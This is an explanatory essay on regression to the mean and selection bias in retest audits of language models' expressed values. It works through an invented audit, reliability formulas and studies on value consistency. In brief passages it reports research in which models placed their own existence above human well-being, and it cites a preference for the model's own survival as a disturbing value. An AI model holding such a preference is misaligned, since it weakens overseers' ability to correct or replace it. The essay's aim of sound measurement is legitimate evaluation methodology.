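# Selection bias when auditing the stability of an AI system's strongest values

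## What a stability audit measures and where selection enters

A stability audit of an AI system tests whether the values it expresses stay the same when someone repeats a question, rewords it or puts pressure on the answer. The system is nearly always a large language model, which generates text by sampling each piece from a probability distribution learned from a very large body of writing, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), the researcher Jared Moore said that a person with a bias acts similarly across many circumstances, and that nobody had yet established that language models do. His team put 8,000 questions on 300 topics to several models and found the largest ones fairly consistent overall, but much less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia, where people most want to know what a model's values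 are.

### How auditors elicit values

The unit of an audit is the value item, a single question or forced choice through which a model can endorse or reject a value. In the simplest kind, the model gives a rating. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had eight models complete a psychological inventory of eighteen statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, rated on a six-point scale. They added 42 forced-choice questions with a total of 119 fixed positions, and scored each position by how often the model endorsed it. All eight models also took the surveys under changed conditions, and the baseline figures come from ten administrations per model.

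Ratings have a poor record with language models. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, recount how results from human questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answer. A choice between two options needs no shared scale, and an auditor can swap the options to cancel any pull towards the one that comes first. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, built a whole ranking this way. They showed models two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, in both orders and over repeated samples, and took the share of samples favouring outcome x over outcome y as a probability. To these shares they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ²:

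P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Sorting the fitted means ranks all outcomes, including pairs that the model never saw together. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) gives a simple example of the underlying count. Its 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs, each pair went to the model ten times, and the preference probability is the number of choices for one side divided by ten. Each of the ten answers is a draw, meaning one sampled answer to one prompt.

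Whether a value counts as strong depends on both the model and how the question is asked. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, measured the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values (security, power, benevolence and so on) in ten models, once by questionnaire and once through concrete dilemmas. Benevolence and tradition had higher relative priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire in all ten models, while conformity had lower relative priority in nine.

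### Which values count as strongest

Auditors look at the strongest values first for practical reasons. A value that a model endorses nearly every time seems more likely to shape its conduct than one it endorses about half the time, and a disturbing value is more concerning the more firmly the model expresses it. Mazeika and colleagues highlighted cases in which models placed their own existence above human well-being. Retesting also costs money, and there is little to retest if a value never showed clearly at the start.

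"Strongest" can mean most often endorsed, in which case the evidence is a count of endorsements. Lopez-Sola and colleagues report positions that every model endorsed every time it was asked. However, a model that endorses a position only 80% of the time would still endorse it ten times out of ten in about one of every nine sets of ten trials.

"Strongest" can also mean most extreme on a scale. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated items from −10 to 10. Repeated ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of about 2.4 to 2.5 points, partly because each rating depended on which other items were in the prompt. Averages over many ratings were far steadier, with a standard error of about 0.65. An auditor who picks extreme items from single ratings therefore uses much noisier data than one who picks from averages.

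"Strongest" can also mean ranked first, in which case a value can lose first place because another value rose. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models perform Q-sorts ten times per setting, ranking a whole set of statements each time. The run-to-run stability coefficient was 1.000 for Qwen3-32B and 0.473 for GPT-5.1, although both ran at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from sampling.

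These meanings can give different results for the same item. A model might endorse honesty in all 20 draws but rate it 7 out of 10 and rank it below preventing harm.

### The audit in four steps

The usual stability audit runs as follows.

1. Measure many value items. This first measurement is the baseline.
2. Select the items with the strongest results. The selection rule states which baseline results qualify.
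3. Measure the selected items again under a changed condition. This is the retest.
4. Report how far the results fell.

The changed condition can be as small as a paraphrase or the passage of time. Lopez-Sola and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, to give the model the role of a philosopher or a tax accountant. Zhang and colleagues demanded a binding choice under high stakes and time pressure. Trhlik and colleagues embedded the same choice in a writing task, such as a news article or a Reddit post.

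The second step is easy to overlook because researchers rarely call it selection. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, took outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each model's fitted ranking and found that offering a highly ranked outcome did not make the model write better. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, focused on two of seven dimensions of behaviour because these had shifted most clearly in a preliminary run, and then wrote new questions for both. Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards what the user says or seems to want, may also involve selection. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), for example, keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly before any pressure.

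### A value ranking and its retest

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) collected 366,120 forced-choice answers from eight models at temperature 0. The three measured layers of the "authority stack" are values, kinds of evidence, and sources of information. For the value layer, Lee paired Schwartz's ten values in all 45 combinations and crossed the pairs with seven professional domains, three levels of severity, and three deadlines. Each of the resulting 2,835 conditions had five variants, and for each variant the model itself wrote a new dilemma before choosing. A value's win rate is the share of scenarios involving that value in which the model chose it.

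Four models ranked universalism (concern for all people and for nature) first, and four ranked security first. GPT-5 Nano chose security in 97.0% of the scenarios where security was an option, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism in 92.2%. Lee gave each model a subset of the scenarios again after three to four weeks, and between 91.7% and 98.6% of the choices were the same. But a model's answers matched across all five variants in only 57.4% to 69.2% of conditions. Lee concludes from this contrast that the instability comes mainly from framing and only slightly from chance.

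That conclusion is plausible, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because five answers have more opportunities to disagree than two. If every answer had the same chance of departing from the majority, the five-way figures would correspond to agreement between any two variants of roughly 81% to 87%, which is much closer to the retest result. Lee also reports that at least three of five variants agreed in every condition for every model, but this was guaranteed because there were only two possible answers. Lee places the whole study between 16 March and 10 April 2026 but first accessed two of the models on 9 and 10 April, so a retest of those two after three weeks would fall outside that window.

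The study does not indicate that Lee chose the retest subset for its strength, so it is a ranking followed by a retest, with no known selection rule in between. If someone did select by strength, retesting each model's first-ranked value would be fairly safe from selection bias, because a win rate rests on 2,835 scenarios and its 95% interval extends only about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points either way. Retesting the individual scenarios in which security won would be riskier, because each of those wins is a single answer. Variants also agreed least in the closest contests, those between security and universalism, which compete for first place in most of the models.

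### What the auditor wants and what subtraction gives

A few symbols make the problem precise.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | number of value items at baseline |
| n | number of draws per item |
| pᵢ | true rate of item i at baseline: the share of endorsing answers over unlimited draws |
| Xᵢ | number of the n baseline draws that endorse the value |
| p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ/n | observed rate at baseline |
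| qᵢ, q̂ᵢ | true rate and observed rate at retest |
| S | the selected items, here all items with Xᵢ ≥ c for some threshold c |

The auditor wants the average change in the true rates of the selected items:

Δ = average over S of (qᵢ − pᵢ)

If Δ is negative, the values really did weaken. But nobody observes pᵢ or qᵢ, so the usual report substitutes the observed rates:

D = average over S of (q̂ᵢ − p̂ᵢ)

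Adding and subtracting the true rates shows how the two quantities differ:

D = Δ + average over S of (q̂ᵢ − qᵢ) − average over S of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)

The middle term is the retest error. Its draws are new and played no part in the selection, so it averages out to zero over repeated audits. The last term is the baseline error, which selection biases. This error would also average out over all m items, but the items in S were selected for a high p̂ᵢ, and chance can raise p̂ᵢ above pᵢ. The baseline error therefore tends to be positive among the selected items, and D tends to show a fall even when every qᵢ equals pᵢ.

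### Three sources of noise

The most familiar source of noise is the sampling of answers. An observed rate from n independent draws has a standard deviation of √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n), which is about 0.13 for a true rate of 0.8 and ten draws. This noise appears in ordinary questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), each model received three items twice with identical prompts, and 70.5% of the pairs of answers matched exactly. Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all of the noise, because a provider processes requests in batches and on different machines, so the probabilities behind an answer fluctuate between identical requests (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

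*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which is the variation that comes from asking these questions rather than other, equally good ones. An auditor needs to account for both when making claims about "the model's values" in general, but only for prediction noise if the claims are limited to the listed items.

The wording of prompts is a second source of variation, and studies disagree about how large its effect is. Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings correlated highly across seven languages, altered punctuation, rephrased questions and different option labels. Trhlik and colleagues agree that paraphrasing does little, but they found that changing the writing task around the choice shifted the rates at which models traded one outcome against another by a median factor of 2.47. Whether wording counts as noise depends on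 how the true rate pᵢ is defined. The effect of phrasing is part of pᵢ if pᵢ refers to one exact prompt. But if pᵢ refers to a value however it is phrased, a prompt that happens to favor the value raises p̂ᵢ just as lucky draws do, and repeating the same prompt will never reveal this.

Models also change after release, often without a change of name. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 commercial access points every hour for more than four months and detected, for example, nine likely changes across 14 access points at the provider Fireworks and eleven across 71 at Chutes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit of simulated investment decisions after a year. Of the four models, two had been retired and one was no longer available by the same route. The fourth kept its identifier and still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly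 as before. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it serves a model, from product drift, where the name comes to refer to a different model or to none. Either kind can change the true rates, so it belongs in Δ. But if the auditor wants to measure the effect of rewording or pressure, drift is noise, because the subtraction does not separate a provider's update from the effect of the new prompt.

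### An invented audit

The following audit is invented. This lets us check how close each method comes to the true rates, which are unknown in a real audit.

An auditor has m = 100 value items. One of them might ask whether a manager should tell a client about a mistake today or wait until the repair is finished, with the first answer counting as an endorsement of honesty. The model answers each item n = 20 times, and the draws are independent. The true rates follow a Beta(14, 6) distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with these properties:

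mean = 14/(14 + 6) = 0.70

variance = (14 × 6)/(20² × 21) = 0.01, so standard deviation = 0.10

Most items therefore have true rates between 0.60 and 0.80, and few are above 0.90. For an item at the mean, the observed rate over 20 draws has a standard deviation of √(0.70 × 0.30/20), also about 0.10, so chance adds about as much spread to the observed rates as real differences between items do.

The auditor selects every item endorsed in at least c = 18 of 20 draws, an observed rate of 0.90 or more. On average, about ten of the 100 items pass. An item with a true rate of 0.90 passes with probability 0.68. An item with the average true rate of 0.70 passes with probability of about 0.035, but the list has many more items near 0.70 than near 0.90. At the retest, the model answers each selected item another 20 times, and the auditor subtracts one observed rate from the other.

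## Why the strongest scores fall when measured again

The ten or so items that pass the auditor's threshold will probably score lower at the retest even if the model has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, in which items picked for extreme scores tend to score nearer the average when measured again. How far the scores fall depends on how far above the average they were and how much of the baseline was noise.

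### Galton's families

The name "regression to the mean" comes from Francis Galton's study of height, *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which compared 928 adult children with their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights into one "mid-parent" height. Children of tall couples were taller than average, but by only two-thirds as much as their parents. The population average was 68¼ inches, so a couple at 71¼ inches would have children averaging about 70¼ inches. Children of short couples were closer to the average in the same proportion. Galton had found a similar pattern in the sizes of seeds some years earlier.

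Galton explained this regression by arguing that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from earlier ancestors, whose average height is close to that of the whole population, so the child tends to be closer to average than its parents. But he also read his table the other way round and found that the parents of tall children were only one-third as far above average as the children. (The two fractions differ because the average height of two people varies less than the height of one.) Children don't pass height back to their parents, so regression doesn't require a force that pulls anyone towards the average, only an imperfect correlation between two measurements.

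Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, shows the same effect without inheritance. He simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions. The average was close to 90 mmHg both times, and the two readings correlated at just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people had a high reading, at or above the usual limit of 95 mmHg. Their second readings averaged more than 2 mmHg lower. A clinic that called back only those 285 would see an improvement but miss the people whose pressure had risen to the limit or above. An auditor who retests only the strongest values would likewise miss weaker values that had become strong.

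### The formula

Each observed rate is a true rate plus an error:

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ

Over all the items, before any selection, the errors average zero and do not correlate with the true rates. The variances therefore add up:

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + Var(e)

Reliability, written r, is the share of the variance in observed rates that comes from differences in true rates:

r = Var(p) / Var(p̂)

Now suppose that nothing changes before the retest. The retest rate is the same true rate plus a new error, q̂ᵢ = pᵢ + e′ᵢ. The two observed rates have only the true rate in common, so their covariance is Var(p). The slope of the best straight line for predicting the retest from the baseline is the covariance divided by the variance of the baseline:

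slope = Cov(p̂, q̂) / Var(p̂) = Var(p) / Var(p̂) = r

The line passes through the average of all items, which is the same on both occasions. So:

expected retest = mean + r × (observed − mean)

The strongest scores don't fall if the reliability is 1, but they should fall all the way to the average if it is 0, because the items then differ only by luck. The formula also accounts for Senn's result. If the readings follow a bell curve, his 285 people averaged about 100 mmHg on the first reading, 10 above the overall mean. With a correlation of just under 0.8, their average should fall by a little over a fifth of that difference.

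Psychologists use a regression line to estimate a person's true score from their observed score. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (Schmukle, 2025) explains why high observed scores tend to exceed true scores. Errors don't correlate with true scores, but they do correlate with observed scores, because each observed score contains its own error. That correlation is √(1 − r), where r is the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, the correlation is about 0.71, and someone who scores 70 on a test with a mean of 50 has an expected true score of 60.

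Regression to the mean describes averages, so some individual high scores will rise when measured again. A blog post, *Measurement Error, Regression to the Mean, and Group Differences*, simulates 10,000 IQ scores with a mean of 100 and a reliability of 0.80, and lists the 31 people who scored exactly 130. Their retests averaged 124, as the formula predicts, but five of the 31 scored higher than before. Each person's retest tends towards their own true score, which is below 130 for most people who score 130. Likewise, we should expect an item with a true rate of 0.95 that scored 0.90 at baseline to rise.

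### The reliability of a count of answers

For yes/no answers, the reliability depends on the number of draws and on how much the items really differ. Let the true rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, and let the model answer each item n times independently. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) gives the two variances involved. The variance between items is

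Var(p) = ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1))

and the variance of a single answer around its item's true rate, averaged over the items, is

E[p(1 − p)] = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

Averaging n draws divides the second quantity by n and leaves the first as it is. The second is also exactly a + b times the first, so nearly everything cancels:

r = Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n) = 1 / (1 + (a + b)/n) = n / (n + a + b)

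When the number of draws n equals a + b, half of the variance in the measured scores is noise. A large a + b means that the true rates lie close together, so the auditor needs more draws to tell them apart.

Keats and Lord (1962), in *A Theoretical Distribution for Mental Test Scores*, derived the same expression for people answering n test questions. They showed that it equals the correlation between two tests of equal length, so an auditor can measure it directly by running the whole baseline twice and correlating the results. An auditor can also estimate the reliability r from a single run. The average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) over the items estimates the noise variance, and dividing this by the variance of the observed rates gives 1 − r.

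The straight line is exact when the true rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. An item with X endorsements in n draws then has an expected true rate of (a + X)/(a + b + n), which is the formula above in another form. With other distributions, the line is only the best straight-line approximation. Suppose half the items had a true rate of 1.00 and the other half 0.40. An item endorsed in 20 of 20 draws would almost certainly have a true rate of 1.00, so its score would not fall, although the formula predicts a fall of about 2 percentage points. Keats and Lord found that the Beta model very closely reproduced the joint scores of 1,000 people on two matched halves of a test. The auditor has to check whether the model suits a particular language model's values, for instance by comparing the predicted spread of endorsement counts with the actual one.

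### The expected fall in the invented audit

In the invented audit a + b = 14 + 6 = 20 and n = 20, so the reliability is 20/40 = 0.5. The average true rate is 0.70. An item endorsed in 19 of 20 draws has an observed rate of 0.95, and therefore:

expected retest = 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.825

The item should lose 12.5 points even if the model hasn't changed. The selection rule accepts counts of 18, 19 and 20, which occur with the following frequencies under the Beta distribution.

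| Endorsements at baseline | Items, on average | Observed rate | Expected retest | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 6.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 points |
| 19 of 20 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 12.5 points |
| 20 of 20 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 15 points |
| All selected | 10.1 | 0.923 | 0.812 | 11 points |

The selected items average 0.923 at baseline and should average 0.812 at the retest, a fall of about 11 points. In a single audit, chance would move that fall by about 3 points either way. Items that the model endorsed every time at baseline should fall furthest, by 15 points.

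The fall looks worse if the auditor applies the threshold again. Only about three of the ten selected items would reach 18 of 20 a second time, so an auditor could report that seven of ten strong values were unstable, even though none of the model's true rates had changed. About seven of the other items would reach the threshold for the first time if they were retested, but the auditor did not retest them. On average, fewer than one of the 100 items has a true rate of 0.90 or more, so most of the ten were never as strong as the baseline suggested.

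### What more draws can remove

Taking more draws per item reduces the fall caused by sampling noise. With 200 draws, reliability rises to 200/220, or about 0.91, and an item observed at 0.95 has an expected retest score of 0.927, a fall of about 2 points.

More draws also change which items qualify. Only one or two items would now pass the 0.90 threshold, instead of ten. If the auditor lowers the threshold to about 0.835 to keep roughly ten items, their average true rate is about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the ten that passed with 20 draws. More generally, Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that when the share of selected items stays fixed, less noise never lowers their average true value. This isn't guaranteed with a fixed threshold, because the number of selected items also changes.

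However, repeated draws remove only the errors that differ from one draw to the next. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works this out for panels of judges. If each judgment has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of an average of k judgments is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

which never falls below ρσ², however large k becomes. Twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove as much bias as 1.1 independent judges would. Draws from a single prompt share the effect of its wording in the same way.

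In the invented audit, we can suppose that a quarter of the variance in true rates, 0.0025 of the 0.01, comes from the wording of each item and the rest from the values themselves. If the retest uses the same wording, the reliability for 200 draws is still 0.91, and an item observed at 0.95 should fall by 2 points. With new wording, only the variance from the values carries over, so the reliability drops to 0.0075/0.011, or 0.68, and the same item should fall by 8 points. Even with unlimited draws, an item observed at 0.95 would fall by about 6 points.

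The auditor can reduce the expected fall to between 3 and 4 points by spreading the same 200 draws over ten wordings of each item, with 20 draws for each wording. The wording effects then partly cancel, which raises the reliability for new wordings to 0.86. How much this helps in practice depends on how large the wording effects are.

### Temperature 0

Answers still vary at temperature 0, where a model is meant to give its most probable answer every time, so there is still noise that can make scores regress. Atil, Chittams and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Stability*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions five times, at temperature 0 and with fixed random seeds. On a typical task, all five answers matched for between 88% and 99% of the questions, depending on the model. On college mathematics, Llama-3-70B gave the same answer all five times for only 39% of them. Those models are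 old now, but the serving noise that Chauvin and colleagues describe has the same effect.

Wording is the more serious problem. At temperature 0, twenty repetitions of one prompt tend to give twenty copies of one answer, so the observed rate is close to either 0 or 1. If the auditor wants to know how often the model endorses a value across wordings, those twenty answers are worth about as much as one. Suppose the Beta(14, 6) distribution describes the shares of wordings under which the model endorses each value. The reliability of one wording is then

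r = 1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 0.05

and an item with a perfect score has an expected endorsement rate of 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.71, under new wordings. The apparent fall is 29 points, more than twice as large as for an item at 19 of 20 in the original audit. Temperature 0 has hidden the noise from the baseline without removing it from the comparison. Lee's temperature-0 choices, which held up better on repetition than across variants, fit this pattern.

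An auditor could not detect the problem from a baseline with only one answer per item. *RAR^2* (2026), which applies the Beta model to repeated yes/no verdicts by an AI judge, shows that one verdict per item contains no information about reliability, because any mixture of real differences and noise with the same average produces the same pattern of single answers. Steadier answers aren't necessarily better measurements either. In the same work, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next piece of text, made the judge's verdicts more stable but lowered their agreement with human experts by more than 15%.

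### Change plotted against baseline

Suppose the auditor retests all 100 items and plots the change in each against its baseline. This looks like a fairer analysis, since it leaves nothing out, but the same noise produces a slope:

slope = Cov(q̂ − p̂, p̂) / Var(p̂) = r − 1

When change is plotted against baseline score, the baseline error appears on both axes, with opposite signs. An item whose baseline score was too high by chance lies too far to the right and shows too large a fall. In the invented audit, the slope is −0.5. On average, items at 0.95 fall by 12.5 points, items at 0.45 rise by 12.5, and items at 0.70 don't change. Strong values seem to weaken and weak ones to strengthen, and an auditor could easily mistake this for the model becoming more moderate.

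Medical researchers have drawn this kind of conclusion about blood pressure drugs. In many trials, pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest pressure, and researchers inferred that the drugs were more potent in them. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, report that the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. They also show that two unrelated measurements with equal variance give a correlation of −0.71 between baseline and change. In the invented audit the correlation is −0.5. Testing such a correlation against zero will therefore show "convergence" in almost any data.

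The right comparison is with r − 1. Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction by the statistician Nils Blomqvist, which recovers the slope for the true values from the observed slope b and the share of noise k = 1 − r:

true slope = (b + k) / (1 − k)

If the values did not change, b equals −k and the true slope is zero. If the auditor finds b = −0.6 where noise alone would give −0.5, the true slope is (−0.6 + 0.5)/0.5 = −0.2, so the values moved a fifth of the way towards the average.

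The correction is accurate only if the estimate of k is. An auditor who wrongly took the reliability to be 0.6 would get −0.33 from the same data. Wording can cause a larger error. In the example where wording supplies a quarter of the variance in true rates, a reworded retest of an unchanged model gives b = −0.625. If the auditor estimated k by repeating identical prompts, the corrected slope is −0.25. Every value then appears to have moved a quarter of the way towards the average, but only because the items are no longer helped or hurt by their original wording.

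### Separating noise from real change

Strong scores can also weaken because the values themselves converge. A model under pressure might answer everything more hesitantly, which would weaken both strong endorsements and strong rejections. The spread of the observed rates helps distinguish this from regression to the mean. Convergence narrows the spread, while noise alone reorders the items but leaves the spread as wide as before, because the retest adds new random errors. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend the ratio of retest variance to baseline variance in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, which examines the claim that stroke patients regain a fixed proportion of the movement they have lost. In three sets of patient data the ratio was 0.39, 0.07 and 0.13, far below the 1 expected from regression to the mean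 alone.

The ratio is useful in an audit because rewording alone leaves it near 1, provided that the new wordings vary as much as the old ones and both occasions use the same number of draws. However, it has low power. If all values in the invented audit moved a fifth of the way towards the average, the ratio would be about 0.83, but with 100 items chance alone typically moves it by about 17% in either direction, so only a strong convergence would stand out. Chiolero and colleagues point out that a ratio of 1 does not rule out convergence either, because items that change by different amounts for unrelated reasons widen the spread again.

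Ceilings also narrow the spread, because no rate can exceed 1. If an update raises every rate by 0.20 up to that limit, an item at 0.60 gains the full 0.20 but an item at 0.95 gains only 0.05, so the weak values seem to be catching up. To test for this, Goldsmith and colleagues fit one model in which everyone gains the same amount up to the maximum score and others in which the gain depends on the baseline, then compare how well they predict patients left out of the fitting. The constant-gain model predicted best in simulated data with a constant gain and a ceiling, but did worse than the others in the three real datasets. An auditor can run the same comparison on value items, or avoid the ceiling by replacing items near 1.00 with harder choices.

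In the simple case of drift, an update lowers every rate by the same amount. This lowers the average of all the items but hardly affects the spread or the slope. Regression to the mean, by contrast, does not change that average.

| What happened between the tests | Average of all items | Spread of observed rates | Slope of change on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but noise | Same | Same | r − 1 |
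| Values converged on the average | Can stay the same | Usually narrower | Steeper than r − 1 |
| Every rate fell equally | Lower | About the same | About r − 1 |
| Every rate rose, up to the ceiling | Higher | Narrower | Steeper than r − 1 |

An auditor who retests only the selected items can't make any of these comparisons. Retesting all 100 also lets the auditor select the items that are strongest at the retest and look up their baseline scores. Regression works in both directions. In an example from *Regressive research*, the quarter of cases that scored lowest on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, but only 0.35 below the mean on the other measure. In the invented audit, the items that reach 18 of 20 at the retest would seem to have risen by 11 points since the baseline. If strong values appear to weaken when sorted by the baseline, and to strengthen by as much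 when sorted by the retest, the data give no reason to think that the model changed.

The most useful extra data come from running the original prompts a second time, on all the items, at the same time as the retest. In the invented audit this requires another 2,000 answers. If the model has not changed since the first run, the correlation between the first and second runs gives the reliability for those exact prompts. A shift in the average between these runs indicates that the provider has updated the model. If the ten selected items score about 0.81 in the second run as well as under the new prompts, the new wording or the pressure had no effect on them.

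## Which way the bias points

Regression to the mean makes an unchanged model's strongest values look weaker at the retest. The measurement noise that causes this can also hide a real weakening or make a value look stronger than it is. The direction of the bias depends on what the auditor selects and which numbers the auditor compares.

In the simplest model in *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026), an analyst computes many estimates of one quantity and reports the one that scores highest on some criterion. The reported estimate tends to be too high if the score correlates positively with the estimate's error, too low if the correlation is negative, and right on average if there is no correlation. In an audit, the score is usually the baseline rate p̂ᵢ, so a reported p̂ᵢ tends to be too high. The change is the retest rate minus p̂ᵢ, so it tends to be too low. The retest rate alone does not include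 the error in p̂ᵢ, so it is right on average.

The table applies this to the invented audit, assuming that no true rate has changed.

| What the auditor selects | What the auditor reports | Bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest items | Retest minus the selecting baseline | An 11-point fall: erosion overstated | Good luck at baseline does not recur |
| Strongest items | The selecting baseline as the value's strength | 11 points too high: strength overstated | The rate includes the luck that helped the item qualify |
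| Weakest items | Retest minus the selecting baseline | A 13-point rise: erosion hidden | Bad luck at baseline does not recur |
| The ten items that fell most | Their average fall | A fall of roughly 25 points: vulnerability overstated | Luck in both measurements helps an item qualify |
| Items the model still answers at retest | The rate among those answers | Either direction | The remaining items are a different set |

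### Strong and weak starting points

The error adds a false fall of 11 points to any real change. If the true rates of the selected items fell by 5 points, the subtraction would show a fall of about 16. If they rose by 11 points, it would show no change, and the auditor would miss the increase. That matters if the value is disturbing, such as a preference for the model's own survival.

Medical studies face the same problem when they enrol people because a measurement is above a cutoff. For bell-shaped measurements, Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, gives the expected movement towards the mean as

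R = (σ₁ − ρσ₂) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two measurements, ρ is their correlation, z is the distance from the mean to the cutoff in standard deviations, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. In the invented audit, a cutoff of 17.5 endorsements gives R ≈ 0.12, close to the exact 0.11. Linden tests the observed change against R instead of zero. By that standard, a fall of only 3 points among the selected items would suggest that the values had strengthened.

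R is the same size for low scorers, but their scores tend to rise. An auditor might reasonably worry most about the weakest commitments, since they seem closest to giving way. About 12 of the 100 invented items have 10 or fewer endorsements in 20 draws. These items average 0.44 at baseline and should average 0.57 at the retest. If pressure lowered their true rates by 10 points, the auditor would still see a rise of about 3 points and might report that the weak values had held.

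The formula allows an exception when ρσ₂ is larger than σ₁. R is then negative, and the selected cases move further from the mean. This can happen if the retest increases the differences between items, for example by forcing the model to take a definite position. In the invented audit, however, the retest would have to more than double the differences between true rates, which is impossible for any item with a true rate above 0.85.

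### Twenty answers that agree

Quoting the baseline is most tempting when the model gave the same answer every time. But twenty agreeing answers are compatible with a sizeable minority answer. If the model gives another answer with probability u, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, a fact that *CITE* (2026) uses to decide when to stop sampling a model. The one-sided 95% limit is the value of u at which this probability falls to 5%:

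(1 − u)²⁰ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that gives the opposite answer 14% of the time would still give the same answer 20 times in a row in about 5% of attempts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on a subjective task by how often a model repeated its most frequent answer over five runs. A model that gives a different answer 45% of the time would get a perfect score on that measure about as often. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 successes in 604 attempts at an engineering task, which by the same calculation is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.5%.

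The 14% limit also assumes that the auditor chose the item before seeing the answers. In the invented audit, an item that reaches 20 of 20 has an expected true rate of 0.85, or an average minority rate of 15%, and the "95%" limit is too low for slightly more than half of the unanimous items. A limit that covers all 100 items at once has to divide the 5% among them, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes. That gives 1 − (0.05/100)^(1/20), or about 32%.

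The draws must also be independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, collected between 6,338 and 11,200 answers per model by running each short scenario 30 or 50 times. At temperature 0 the runs agreed so often that the median model's answers carried about as much information as 227 independent observations, roughly one per scenario. If a claim is about other wordings, all repeats of one wording count as a single draw, and the limit on the minority rate is 95%.

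### The items that moved most

Audit reports often illustrate their findings with the values that changed most. Even if no true rate changed in the invented audit, the difference between two observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the largest fall among 100 items would average roughly 35 points.

A second team that repeated the whole audit would probably find a similar largest fall, because that figure varies by only about 6 points between audits, compared with 14 points for an item chosen in advance. Biau gives a more extreme example with 2,981 candidate estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0. The highest estimate averages 0.354 with a standard deviation of 0.033, but two repetitions have only a 1 in 2,981 chance of selecting the same candidate. Agreement between audits on how far "the most fragile value" fell is therefore weak evidence that any value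 is fragile. Agreement on which value fell the most would be more informative.

Selecting the largest movements in either direction exaggerates their size but does not favor rises or falls. In an unchanged model, about half of the selected items would have risen. An auditor who calls them all "unstable" still overstates how much the model's values move.

A rule that removes steady items has a similar effect. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of small language models on 2,000 exam questions, with ten answers per question from each version. It excluded questions that both versions always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, because any change there was undetectable. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy improved reliably on 163 of the 454 remaining questions where it had been low, and fell on none. It fell on 105 of the 187 where it had been high,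 and improved on none.

Sampling noise explains little of this apparent regression to the mean. The reliability for Llama 3 was 0.973, so noise should lower a question at 90% accuracy by less than 2 points. The exclusion rule matters more. A question that Llama 3 always answered correctly stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 sometimes got it wrong, so every such question that remained had to decline. The rule also raises the overall rate of change. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 28% of all questions changed reliably, compared with 86% of those that remained after the exclusions.

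### Refusals and changing denominators

A model under pressure may refuse to answer or give an answer that the auditor cannot classify. Suppose it endorsed honesty in 16 of 20 baseline draws and rejected it in 4, then at the retest endorsed it in 8, rejected it in 2 and refused to answer in 10. If the auditor excludes refusals, the endorsement rate is 80% both times, although the model endorsed honesty half as often at the retest. If refusals had replaced only the four rejections, the rate would have risen to 100% with the same 16 endorsements.

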